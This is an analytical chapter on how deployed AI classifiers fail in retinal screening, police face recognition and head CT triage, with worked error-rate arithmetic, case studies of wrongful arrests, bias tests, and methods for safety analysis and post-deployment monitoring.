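Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to screen for diabetic eye disease. The system rejected many photographs as ungradable, and they describe how the clinics' surroundings and routines affected its performance. Rejecting a poor photograph avoids a guess but leaves the patient without a result, so a nurse has to take another picture or send the patient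 elsewhere.

Excluding rejected photographs from the results can conceal missed disease, as excluding patients did in the study of Epic's second sepsis model. Suppose a system finds 90% of the disease in the photographs it can grade but rejects 21% of patients. If the rejected patients get no further examination and are as likely to have the disease as the others, the programme finds only 71% of the disease. If the clinic refers them all, about one patient in five goes to a specialist because of a bad photograph.

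A rejection rate of 21% is realistic. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) examined images of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. The system classed 20.9% of them as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for human graders. It was also more likely to indicate referral, finding sight-threatening disease in 13.6% of the images it could grade, while the human graders found it in 10.1% of theirs.

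*Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* reports that immediate feedback on image quality reduced the number of rejected images in a later Thai programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of screening in Thailand, found that 79.2% of the system's positive results were correct, compared with 75.6% for retina specialists. For negative results, the figures were 95.5% for the system and 92.4% for the specialists. The confidence intervals overlap, but the system seems to have been no worse than the specialists.

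A quality check that accepts too many poor images is more dangerous than one that rejects too many. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) followed a different system at a health centre in Moga, India. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of these had cataracts. The system rejected only four of the 50 and gave a result for the rest. It detected macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, in only 9 of the 34 eyes that had it. For retinopathy that needed referral, its sensitivity was 78.9% and its specificity 98.1%, so its threshold hardly favoured referral.

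The Moga study also reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for retinopathy of any severity, but the figures appear to be swapped. The system found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the reference grading found it in 189, so the system's sensitivity cannot have been above 66%.

Other recent studies are too small to settle how well such systems work in new places. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) tested one at a general outpatient clinic in Liberia, where only 11 cases needed referral. Even if a system found all 11, its true sensitivity could be as low as 72%.

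### Searching for a face

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two faces are. In a one-to-one search, it compares a face with a single claimed identity, as when a traveller presents a passport. In a one-to-many search, it compares the face with every image in a database. A false match occurs when images of two different people score above the threshold for a match.

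The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the software of many companies. Its one-to-one results, as ROC (2025), an American vendor, presents them, give each product's miss rate at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. That is very low for a passport check. But if f is the false match rate and a database holds N other people, a search for someone who is not in it produces f × N false matches on average, and

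P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

The table applies the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 to databases of different sizes.

| Faces in the database | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (passport check) | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 17,000 (London police watchlist) | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 1.6 million (a NIST one-to-many test) | 1.6 | 80% |
| 12 million (NIST's largest such test) | 12 | over 99.99% |

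The last database size comes from IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor. The calculation treats all comparisons as independent and equally likely to produce a false match, but false matches are more likely between relatives and between people of the same sex, age and ethnicity. Police can set a stricter threshold for a large database. To keep the chance of a false match to 1 in 1,000 when searching 12 million faces, the software would need a false match rate of about 1 in 12 billion, and a threshold that strict would miss more true matches.

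Some searches use no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes identification, where the software returns only faces that score above a threshold, from investigation, where it returns a fixed number of the best candidates. An investigation search always returns candidates, so if the culprit is not in the database, every one of them is wrong.

### Why a false match looks right

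Face recognition software searches a large database for people who resemble the person in the search image. An officer who compares the two photographs and sees a likeness has therefore learned little, since the two would look alike whether or not the match is right. A larger database makes this problem worse because it is likely to contain a closer lookalike.

The same problem affects witnesses. Suppose, using invented rates, that a witness picks a guilty suspect from a set of photographs 80% of the time, and an innocent suspect whom police found through, say, a car registration 10% of the time. The witness's choice is then eight times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If police began with a 50% probability of guilt, the choice raises it to 89%. But if the innocent suspect is the closest lookalike among millions of people, the witness might pick him 60% of the time. The choice is then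 only 1.3 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the probability from 50% to 57%. Correlated evidence can therefore seem to confirm guilt while adding little support for it.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes this argument in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The ACLU adds that police choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble the candidate rather than the culprit. An innocent candidate may therefore look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up does.

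### Wrongful arrests

Reason reports that the ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 because of false matches. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and the number of undiscovered cases. The known cases show what happened between the match and the arrest. The table draws on Reason, Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* and *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, and ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

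| Person arrested | Reported check on the match | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina | Photo line-up shown to a witness and his brother | Time cards from work; home 400 miles away |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | Comparison with her licence and social media photographs | Bank records of purchases in Tennessee |
| Jason Killinger, Nevada | None before the arrest | Several identity documents in another name |
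| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky | None, according to his lawsuit | Proof that he was not at the bank |

Richardson and Lipps were arrested on face recognition matches that police had checked only by looking at the likeness again. They were cleared by evidence unrelated to their faces, which police could easily have obtained before the arrests. Richardson spent 86 days in custody and told reporters he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had run the search, denied that face recognition was the deciding factor, but the line-up was the only other investigative step Reason could identify.

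Killinger's arrest resembles the automation bias seen in radiologists. A casino's system had matched him to a man the casino had banned. When his driving licence contradicted the match, the officer suspected Killinger of having an accomplice at the state's licensing department. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes another Jacksonville arrest, one that even a perfect classifier would not have prevented. Someone posing online as a supermarket manager sent the manager's photographs to an undercover officer, and police used face recognition to find the man in the pictures. The software identified the right face, but the manager had not sent the messages.

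Many police forces already have a rule against such arrests. The department that arrested Osorio treats matches only as leads, according to his complaint. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead and ruled that police may not arrest someone on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion. Detroit's 2024 settlement goes further than a leads-only rule by requiring independent evidence before police seek a warrant. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, proposes testing a case by setting aside the software's suggestion and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime.

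### British tests of live recognition

Live face recognition compares the faces of people who walk past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, the British parliament's science office. When the software raises an alert, nearby officers can stop the person.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC system used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. About 400 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff. Mansfield's team at the National Physical Laboratory ran the recordings against about 178,000 custody photographs. At the default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of volunteers when their photographs were on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would raise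 a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000.

Lowering the threshold to 0.56 raised recognition to 94%, but 33 volunteers then triggered false alerts against the full list. Twenty-two of them were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher.

The National Physical Laboratory later used the same recordings to test a Corsight system that Essex Police had used. The table gives results from the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

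| Threshold | People on the list recognised | False alerts, list of 180,000 | Same, Black women only | Expected false alerts, list of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% | under 1 in 20,000 |

The last column relies on the rule that false alerts, when rare, grow in proportion to the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50, a list of 18,000 would produce a false alert for about one Black woman in 375. British police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000, so the National Physical Laboratory judged the system inequitable at that setting.

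The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three volunteers triggered false alerts at that threshold, which the laboratory acknowledges is too few to reveal a difference. A stricter threshold makes false alerts rare for everyone, which limits the harm even if the ratio of false alert rates between groups stays the same.

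The recognition rates are probably optimistic, because the volunteers' reference photographs were taken on the same day as the recordings. In a University of Cambridge study with 188 people in Chelmsford, the Essex system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, according to LiFO's *Έσεξ*, a Greek news report. False identifications were extremely rare.

Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the Cambridge researchers also found the system significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than others. The difference is in misses rather than false alarms, so a wanted person who is white is more likely to walk past unnoticed. In the laboratory's test, Black men had the highest recognition rate and white men the lowest, but chance could explain the gap.

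Essex Police paused its deployments, revised its policies and updated the software. By March 2026 it was preparing to resume, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026). Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That fairly describes the laboratory's results at a threshold of 55 but not at 50 or below.

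### Bias in the national database search

British police also search about 19 million custody images for faces from CCTV, phones and social media, around 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind these searches on about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the correct person was the top candidate in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. To measure false matches, the laboratory searched for people who were not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, these searches returned someone 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women.

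Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test but lowered the share of true matches found to 91.9%. The national database has about 100 times as many images as the test set, so the same threshold would produce many more false matches there.

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator and then an investigating officer inspect each possible match, and police must find corroboration before they act. EU law will also generally require two people to confirm a match. But two people who compare the same faces rely on mostly the same evidence, so the corroboration matters more than the second reviewer.

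After the test, police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office bought new software that can run at settings without significant differences between groups, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. However, Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that officials had known about the bias for more than a year. Forces had complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep using the biased one. A shorter list looks like a loss to investigators because they cannot tell which of the missing people were innocent.

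The ICO, the data protection regulator, had not known about the bias, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", DIGIT reports.

Poor image quality also weakens police face recognition. Scottish inspectors found that a sizeable share of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were too poor for face matching, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. A retinal system is designed to reject poor-quality images before it gives a result.

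### The police's case

The Metropolitan Police credits live facial recognition with about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024, including arrests of people suspected of rape and other violent offences. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a convicted paedophile whom the system flagged while he was walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than 3 million faces and counted 10 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

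Dividing false alerts by faces scanned gives a reassuringly low rate for almost any system. Western Australia's police reported eight false alerts in more than 905,000 scans, or 0.0009%, but the system made only 209 alerts in all, so about 4% of them were wrong. London's rate is low even as a share of alerts. The Home Office linked the system to 962 arrests in the year of the 10 false alerts, so at most about 1% of alerts were false.

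The London figures are also much better than Mansfield's test would predict. At one false alert per 6,000 people, 3 million faces would produce 500 false alerts. A stricter threshold, newer software or an incomplete count of false alerts could explain the difference. The figures leave out misses, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the cameras.

The benefit of police face recognition depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, the Metropolitan Police made more than 170 arrests with one false alert among 470,000 passers-by, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*. A trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and also had one false match, but it cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail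 trial*).

A larger watchlist could catch more people, but it would also raise the false alert rate unless police tightened the threshold. Computer Weekly's *London Assembly member* reports that Zoë Garbett, a London politician who wants the force to stop using face recognition, found that nearly every watchlist was longer than the one before.

The police inspectorate has urged forces to "fully exploit" face recognition for searches of stored images and to check images against the national database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. When police have a picture of an unknown culprit and no other lead, even a list of possible matches that is often wrong can be useful, provided they investigate the people on it before arresting anyone.

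### What follows an error

A patient whom the retinal system wrongly refers loses some time and perhaps money before a specialist corrects the mistake. The specialist can do so because a full eye examination provides information that the photograph lacked. The same patient also stands to benefit from the screening.

A false match in a database search harms someone whose photograph the police already hold and who gains nothing from the search. The unknown person in the CCTV image is unaffected. If police then arrest the wrongly matched person, releasing them later does not restore a lost job or home. In the Richardson and Lipps cases, the steps before the arrest added little independent evidence.

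Live face recognition in Britain is closer to the retinal case, because officers can check a match within minutes by asking for a name and documents. A wrongful stop is still an intrusion, and a community worker wrongly identified by the London system joined a court challenge, which failed in April 2026. Documents also help only if officers believe them over the match, and the officer in Reno did not.

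Misses, unlike false alarms, do more harm in retinal screening than in police face recognition. When a camera fails to recognise a wanted person, the police are no worse off than they were without it. A patient wrongly given the all-clear is reassured, has no specialist to catch the mistake, and may lose sight that earlier treatment would have saved.

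## Safeguards and monitoring for known failure modes

Many of the failures described so far are predictable. Some images will be blurred, hospitals will replace their scanners, and staff will come to trust a classifier that is usually right. Before it installs a classifier, a hospital can list such failure modes and decide how to respond to each one.

### From a list of failures to a design

Engineers call this failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, apply to AI a version that medical physicists developed for radiotherapy:

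1. Map the clinical process, from the scan to the treatment.
2. For each step, list the ways it could fail, with their causes and effects.
3. Score each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence (O), severity (S) and lack of detectability (D).
4. Multiply the scores to get the risk priority number, O × S × D.
5. Add safeguards where the number is highest, then score the process again.

An occurrence score of 1 means the failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and a score of 10 means more than 5%. A detectability score of 10 means staff would notice the failure at most 20% of the time. In Mercolli and colleagues' example of an imaging process, a hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, an unsuitable input 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, and an unreliable model 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. The unreliable model scores highest largely because its wrong outputs look like its right ones, so a better check on the output may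 help as much as a better model.

The scores are expert guesses, and multiplying them can mislead. A frequent nuisance with scores of 9, 2 and 4 gets 72, while a rare but fatal failure with scores of 1, 10 and 6 gets only 60. A hospital should therefore review every failure with a high severity score, even if the product of its three scores is low.

Software that uses a classifier to look for bleeding on head CT scans might move flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's queue, because such bleeding can kill within hours.

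| Failure | Cause | Effect | Chance of detection | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input | Patient moves, or the scanner sends the wrong images | False alarm or meaningless result | High for movement, lower for wrong images | Check the images before analysis |
| Rare type of bleed | Few training examples | Missed bleed | Low unless the radiologist sees it | A radiologist reads every scan and knows the weak spots |
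| New scanner | Distribution shift | More misses or false alarms | Low on one scan, better over many | No use on that scanner until a local test |
| Software outage | Server fault or changed settings | No result | Low if "no result" looks like "no bleed" | Show "not analysed" and alert technical staff |
| Delayed result | Overload or very large files | Urgent scan stays low in the queue | Moderate | A time limit on waiting for the result |
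| Reader over-trust | Long run of correct results | Radiologist overlooks a bleed that the classifier missed | Very low | Reading before seeing the output, and blind audits |

Records of real errors can replace some of the guesswork. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined a bleeding detector at a British teleradiology company, with the vendor among the co-authors. The detector missed 16 bleeds (14.3%) and raised false alarms on 69 scans, or 5.7% of those without a bleed. Nine of the missed bleeds were subarachnoid, meaning in the space around the brain, and the auditing radiologists called eight of those small or tiny. They considered none of the 16 significant. The main causes of false alarms were patient movement (21), tumours that resemble fresh blood (15) and calcified structures (14).

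These rates imply about 1,320 scans, of which the detector got 6.4% wrong. That error rate would correspond to an occurrence score of 10, whereas Mercolli and colleagues gave their unreliable model a 3. But most of the errors were false alarms, which do less harm than misses, so a hospital should score the two separately.

A count of failures also cannot show how risky a circumstance is without the number of similar scans the classifier got right. Movement caused 30% of the false alarms in the British audit, yet *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* found no relevant difference in performance on scans with artefacts or poor positioning. That study included only 435 scans, so it could have missed a moderate difference. For rare bleeds, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage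 Detection* advises more caution with mixed and ventricular types, with trauma patients, and on night shifts.

### Failures that arise between components

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) looks at one step at a time, so it can miss harmful interactions between steps. Suppose the classifier misses 14% of bleeds and a radiologist working alone overlooks 5%. If these failures are independent, 0.7% of bleeds escape both. But if the absence of a flag makes the radiologist less careful, and she overlooks 20% of the bleeds the classifier missed, the share rises to 2.8%. Measuring the classifier and the radiologist separately would not reveal this fourfold increase.

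Mercolli and colleagues supplement FMEA with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must occur together, and an "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient. They recommend putting checks at "or" gates first, and they treat "and" gates as a safety feature. But the "and" gate in the example above gives much less protection than it appears to, because one failure makes the other more likely.

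Patients can come to harm even if every component works as specified. On a busy night, the classifier flags a dozen scans, the software moves them up the queue, and the radiologist reads them in that order. A patient with a small unflagged bleed waits five hours. The hospital had accepted some misses when it chose the threshold, but it had not considered how the new queue would delay care for the patients the classifier missed.

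Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for problems of this kind. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) contrasts it with older methods that look for the failure of single components. For the head CT classifier, the analysis would proceed as follows:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as death or disability because of late treatment.
2. Name the hazards, meaning states that could lead to a loss, such as a scan with a bleed waiting unread for more than an hour.
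3. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each step and what feedback they receive.
4. For each control action, work out how it could create a hazard.
5. Find the possible causes and write requirements that prevent them.

For the fourth step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists six ways in which a control action can become unsafe. Applied to the action "move this scan up the queue", they are:

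- Absent: a scan with a bleed stays where it is.
- Incorrect: a scan without a bleed moves up and delays the others.
- Mistimed: the scan moves up only after the patient has deteriorated.
- Out of order: the software ranks the scan before all its images have arrived.
- Too long: the scan stays at the top after a doctor has already dealt with it.
- Stopped too soon: the scan loses its priority at a change of shift, before anyone reads it.

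Requiring that no head scan wait longer than an hour, whatever its score, limits the harm from several of these failures. The requirement also covers the outage and the delayed result in the earlier table, and the hospital can check compliance using the queue's records.

Analysts using STPA also check whether poor feedback, mistaken beliefs about the system or faulty instructions could lead people to take unsafe actions. For example, a radiologist may believe that the classifier has cleared an unmarked scan when the software never analysed it. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extend the analysis to data collection and model training, where a model could learn a shortcut such as relying on a hospital's marker on an X-ray. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to harms other than death, injury and damage. *From Hazard Identification to Controller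 Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

A safety case turns such an analysis into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. *E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA to supply an assurance argument with requirements, each of which reviewers can trace to the losses it should prevent. For the head CT classifier, the claim might be that it does not delay the treatment of bleeds. The evidence would include waiting times from the queue, the miss rate in a local test and an audit of whether radiologists still find the bleeds that the classifier misses. Evidence about a learned classifier goes out of date, so the safety case should also list changes that require a new test, such as a new scanner or software version.

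### Choosing safeguards

An input check identifies images that the classifier may not handle well. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran a monitoring platform on stored chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform. At one trust, its input check flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, and 90% of those had real quality problems such as bad positioning. But the researchers set the cutoff near the 90th percentile, so the check would flag roughly a tenth of almost any similar set. They also did not test whether the classifiers made more errors on the flagged images, which a hospital would need to know before rejecting those images.

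A limit on use can be more precise when the cause of a problem is known. At the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often crashed on scans from new photon-counting CT machines. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, traced the crashes to large images and thin slices rather than to the machines themselves. Until a new model was ready, the team excluded images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and could keep using the program for other scans from the same machines.

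A second test can check each output as it arrives. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a group of models that assesses how far to trust a commercial bleeding detector's answer, without access to the detector's internal workings. Its developers tested the group on 2,919 head CT studies and proposed different actions for different levels of confidence. However, all these models analyse the same scan, and networks often make the same errors. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a more independent check, in which a train's motion sensor applies the brakes if it detects the train leaning dangerously in a curve, whatever speed the learned controller has chosen. The medical equivalent is a check that uses new information, such as a neurological examination or a repeat scan.

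The hospital can also make sure that staff have time to correct an error before it does lasting harm. Staff can easily correct a patient's place in the queue, but a clot-dissolving drug is hard to reverse and can kill a patient who has an undetected bleed. A sensible rule would let the classifier reorder the queue on its own but require a radiologist's reading before anyone gives such a drug.

Hospitals need a fallback that is fast enough to be practical when the software is off. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists who normally correct the artery program's outlines had to draw them from scratch when it crashed, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Delays were worse with large images because the program often ran for more than an hour before crashing. The specialists could have finished by hand in that time, so a fallback should start after a fixed delay, not when the software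 reports a failure.

Finally, someone must have time to deal with the flags. The British detector flagged about 12.5% of scans, or five a day at a hospital that does 40 head scans daily. If patients arrive at random, the hospital will get ten or more flags on about 12 days a year, and staffing for the average will not be enough on those days. The scanner-integrated detector would produce about eight flags a day at the same hospital. Only 56.7% of its flags were correct, even though 12% of the patients in that study had a bleed.

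### Early signals

Safeguards can stop working without anyone noticing, and the staff who use a classifier are poor at spotting a decline, so a hospital has to measure performance after installation. The quickest signals to check are changes in the images, in the share of cases the classifier flags, and in how often readers agree with it, all of which can be measured without knowing the true diagnosis.

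Luis and colleagues tracked the flag rate with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence for a change:

C_new = max(0, C_old + w)

Here w is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the latest output if the odds of a flag have doubled divided by its probability if the odds are unchanged. Suppose the usual flag rate is 12.5%. Doubling the odds raises it to 22.2%, so each flag adds log(0.222/0.125) = 0.58 to C and each scan without a flag subtracts 0.12. If the odds have doubled, C rises by an average of 0.036 per scan and reaches an alarm limit of 3 after about 80 scans, or seven weeks at a small hospital with 600 head scans a year. A lower limit gives an earlier alarm but more false ones.

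Luis and colleagues used simulations to choose limits that gave each chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across the two chest X-ray products, the charts signalled a change in four findings. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so a hospital that ran 40 of them would expect about two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

The flag rate is also a poor guide to misses. Suppose 50 of the small hospital's 600 patients a year have a bleed. If the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the classifier flags five fewer scans a year out of about 76, which is well within normal variation. The flag rate may also change because the patients have changed, for instance after an icy week with many falls.

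Agreement with readers is ambiguous in a different way. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two trusts to accept or reject the output on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust. At the other, where trainee radiologists did the task alongside their clinical work, it rose from about 70% to 83%, according to the study's statistical model. Nobody can tell without the true diagnoses whether this rise was due to learning or automation bias, and the same is true of the radiologists who rejected fewer pulmonary embolism flags over time.

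### How long it takes to confirm a rise in misses

True diagnoses arrive late and in small numbers. To find out how many bleeds a hospital needs before it can distinguish a miss rate of 20% from the expected 10%, let p₀ be 0.1 and p₁ be 0.2. For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change (the power of the test), the number is approximately

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

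n = [1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4]² / 0.1² ≈ 69

The hospital with 50 bleeds a year would need about 17 months to collect 70, plus the time it takes to confirm the last diagnoses. It would raise the alarm if the classifier missed 12 or more of the 70. A classifier that still had a 10% miss rate would trigger the alarm 4% of the time. One whose miss rate had doubled to 20% would trigger it 77% of the time, slightly below the target because misses come in whole numbers. Over the 70 bleeds, the worse classifier would miss on average seven more than expected at the 10% rate.

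Both rates are realistic for this task. The British detector missed 14.3% of bleeds, and one of three products in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* missed 19 of 283, or 6.7%, in routine use.

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports that the radiology societies' joint statement recommends re-evaluating a model at least once a year and preferably monitoring it continuously. At the small hospital, a yearly test on 50 bleeds with the same limit on false alarms would fail to detect a doubled miss rate 44% of the time. Ten such hospitals could pool their results and have 70 bleeds in less than two months. But if the miss rate had doubled at only one of them, the pooled rate would rise only from 10% to 11%, so they should also compare sites.

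*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that all monitoring should state its error rates in this way. It cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### When readers contaminate the check

Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, and the most common way of monitoring AI was to compare its results with the radiology reports afterwards. This method is convenient, but the radiologists who write the reports have often seen the AI's output first.

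Suppose the head CT classifier misses 14 of 70 bleeds. If the radiologists find all 14, comparing the classifier's results with their reports gives the correct miss rate of 20%. If they trust the classifier and overlook half of the 14, their reports contain only 63 bleeds. The classifier then appears to have missed 7 of 63, or 11%, which is too few to trigger the alarm set at 12 misses. If they overlook all 14, the classifier appears to have missed none.

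Automating the comparison does not remove this problem. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from the reports, software compares them with the classifier's output, and people review the discrepancies. A bleed that both the classifier and the radiologist missed produces no discrepancy, and the language model can add its own errors.

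Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of labels matters. Fifty-one school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without a classifier. Against labels from the public collection used to train the classifier, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without its help to 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the X-rays without seeing the old labels and considered 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy against the new labels rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The new labels may not be closer to the truth, because the three graders often disagreed before they discussed the cases. But whether a classifier appears to help can evidently depend on who supplied the labels.

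Contamination can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to have a complication and doctors prevent it with treatment, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses monitoring only untreated patients, whose outcomes have not been altered by treatment. In the paper's simulations, over-trust in a model could delay the discovery that it had deteriorated. One likely reason is that when doctors treat nearly everyone with a high predicted risk, few untreated patients remain for checking those predictions.

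In a blind audit, an auditor reads a random sample of scans, including unflagged ones, without seeing the classifier's output or the original report, so neither can influence the reading. In the British head CT study, the auditing radiologists read each scan before they saw either. Where software issues results on its own, an audit may be the only regular check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software has classified as normal.

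Audits require many readings when misses are rare. With a 10% miss rate, the small hospital would have about five missed bleeds among some 525 unflagged scans a year, so an auditor who read 100 at random would expect to find about one. Sampling more heavily where misses are more likely can help. Suppose four of the five missed bleeds are among the 75 scans that scored just below the threshold. The auditor could read all 75 and a random tenth of the other 450, for a total of 120, and count each missed bleed in the second group ten times. The estimate would be right on average, but a single extra find in the second group would raise it by ten.

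The hospital could also hide the software's output for a random share of scans until the radiologist has written a report. This produces reports during normal work that the output has not influenced, but those patients lose any benefit of early prioritisation unless the software still sorts the queue.

### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic and in registries

Cook and colleagues describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging programs, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software alerts technical staff when a program crashes, the team checks use and changes in the images every week, and each program has a yearly review that includes user feedback.

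The simplest measure, the number of runs per week, exposed two serious faults. One program stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the description the scanner attached to them. Another stopped after a change in the computer systems, and the team retired it because an alternative was already available. Before this monitoring began in earnest in 2024, the team often learned of such problems from radiologists waiting for results.

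Most of these programs process images or outline organs, and a specialist can see and correct a bad outline. The Mayo experience is therefore good evidence that monitoring can catch outages and crashes early, but weaker evidence that it can detect a rise in a classifier's miss rate.

National registries could supply the numbers that single hospitals lack. According to Chow and colleagues, the American College of Radiology has launched Assess-AI to monitor the performance of imaging AI across the United States. A voluntary British registry recorded where hospitals used AI but not how well it performed.

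### Recalls and incident reports

Recalls show which faults become serious enough for a manufacturer to correct or withdraw a device. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The most common problem, reported for 12 of the 43, concerned how people used the device.

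Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing clinical information raises the risk of recall, but after adjustment for other features, their result is compatible with no effect (1.39 times the recall rate, 95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). Recall rates differed more by type of device, at 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for stand-alone software.

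*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 75% of them to software issues. The examples include delays in starting equipment, wrong doses, and scans that the software lost or sent to several patients. Users can see faults like these, but a classifier that misses 20% of bleeds instead of 10% does not appear broken. A low recall rate is therefore little evidence that error rates have stayed at their stated levels.

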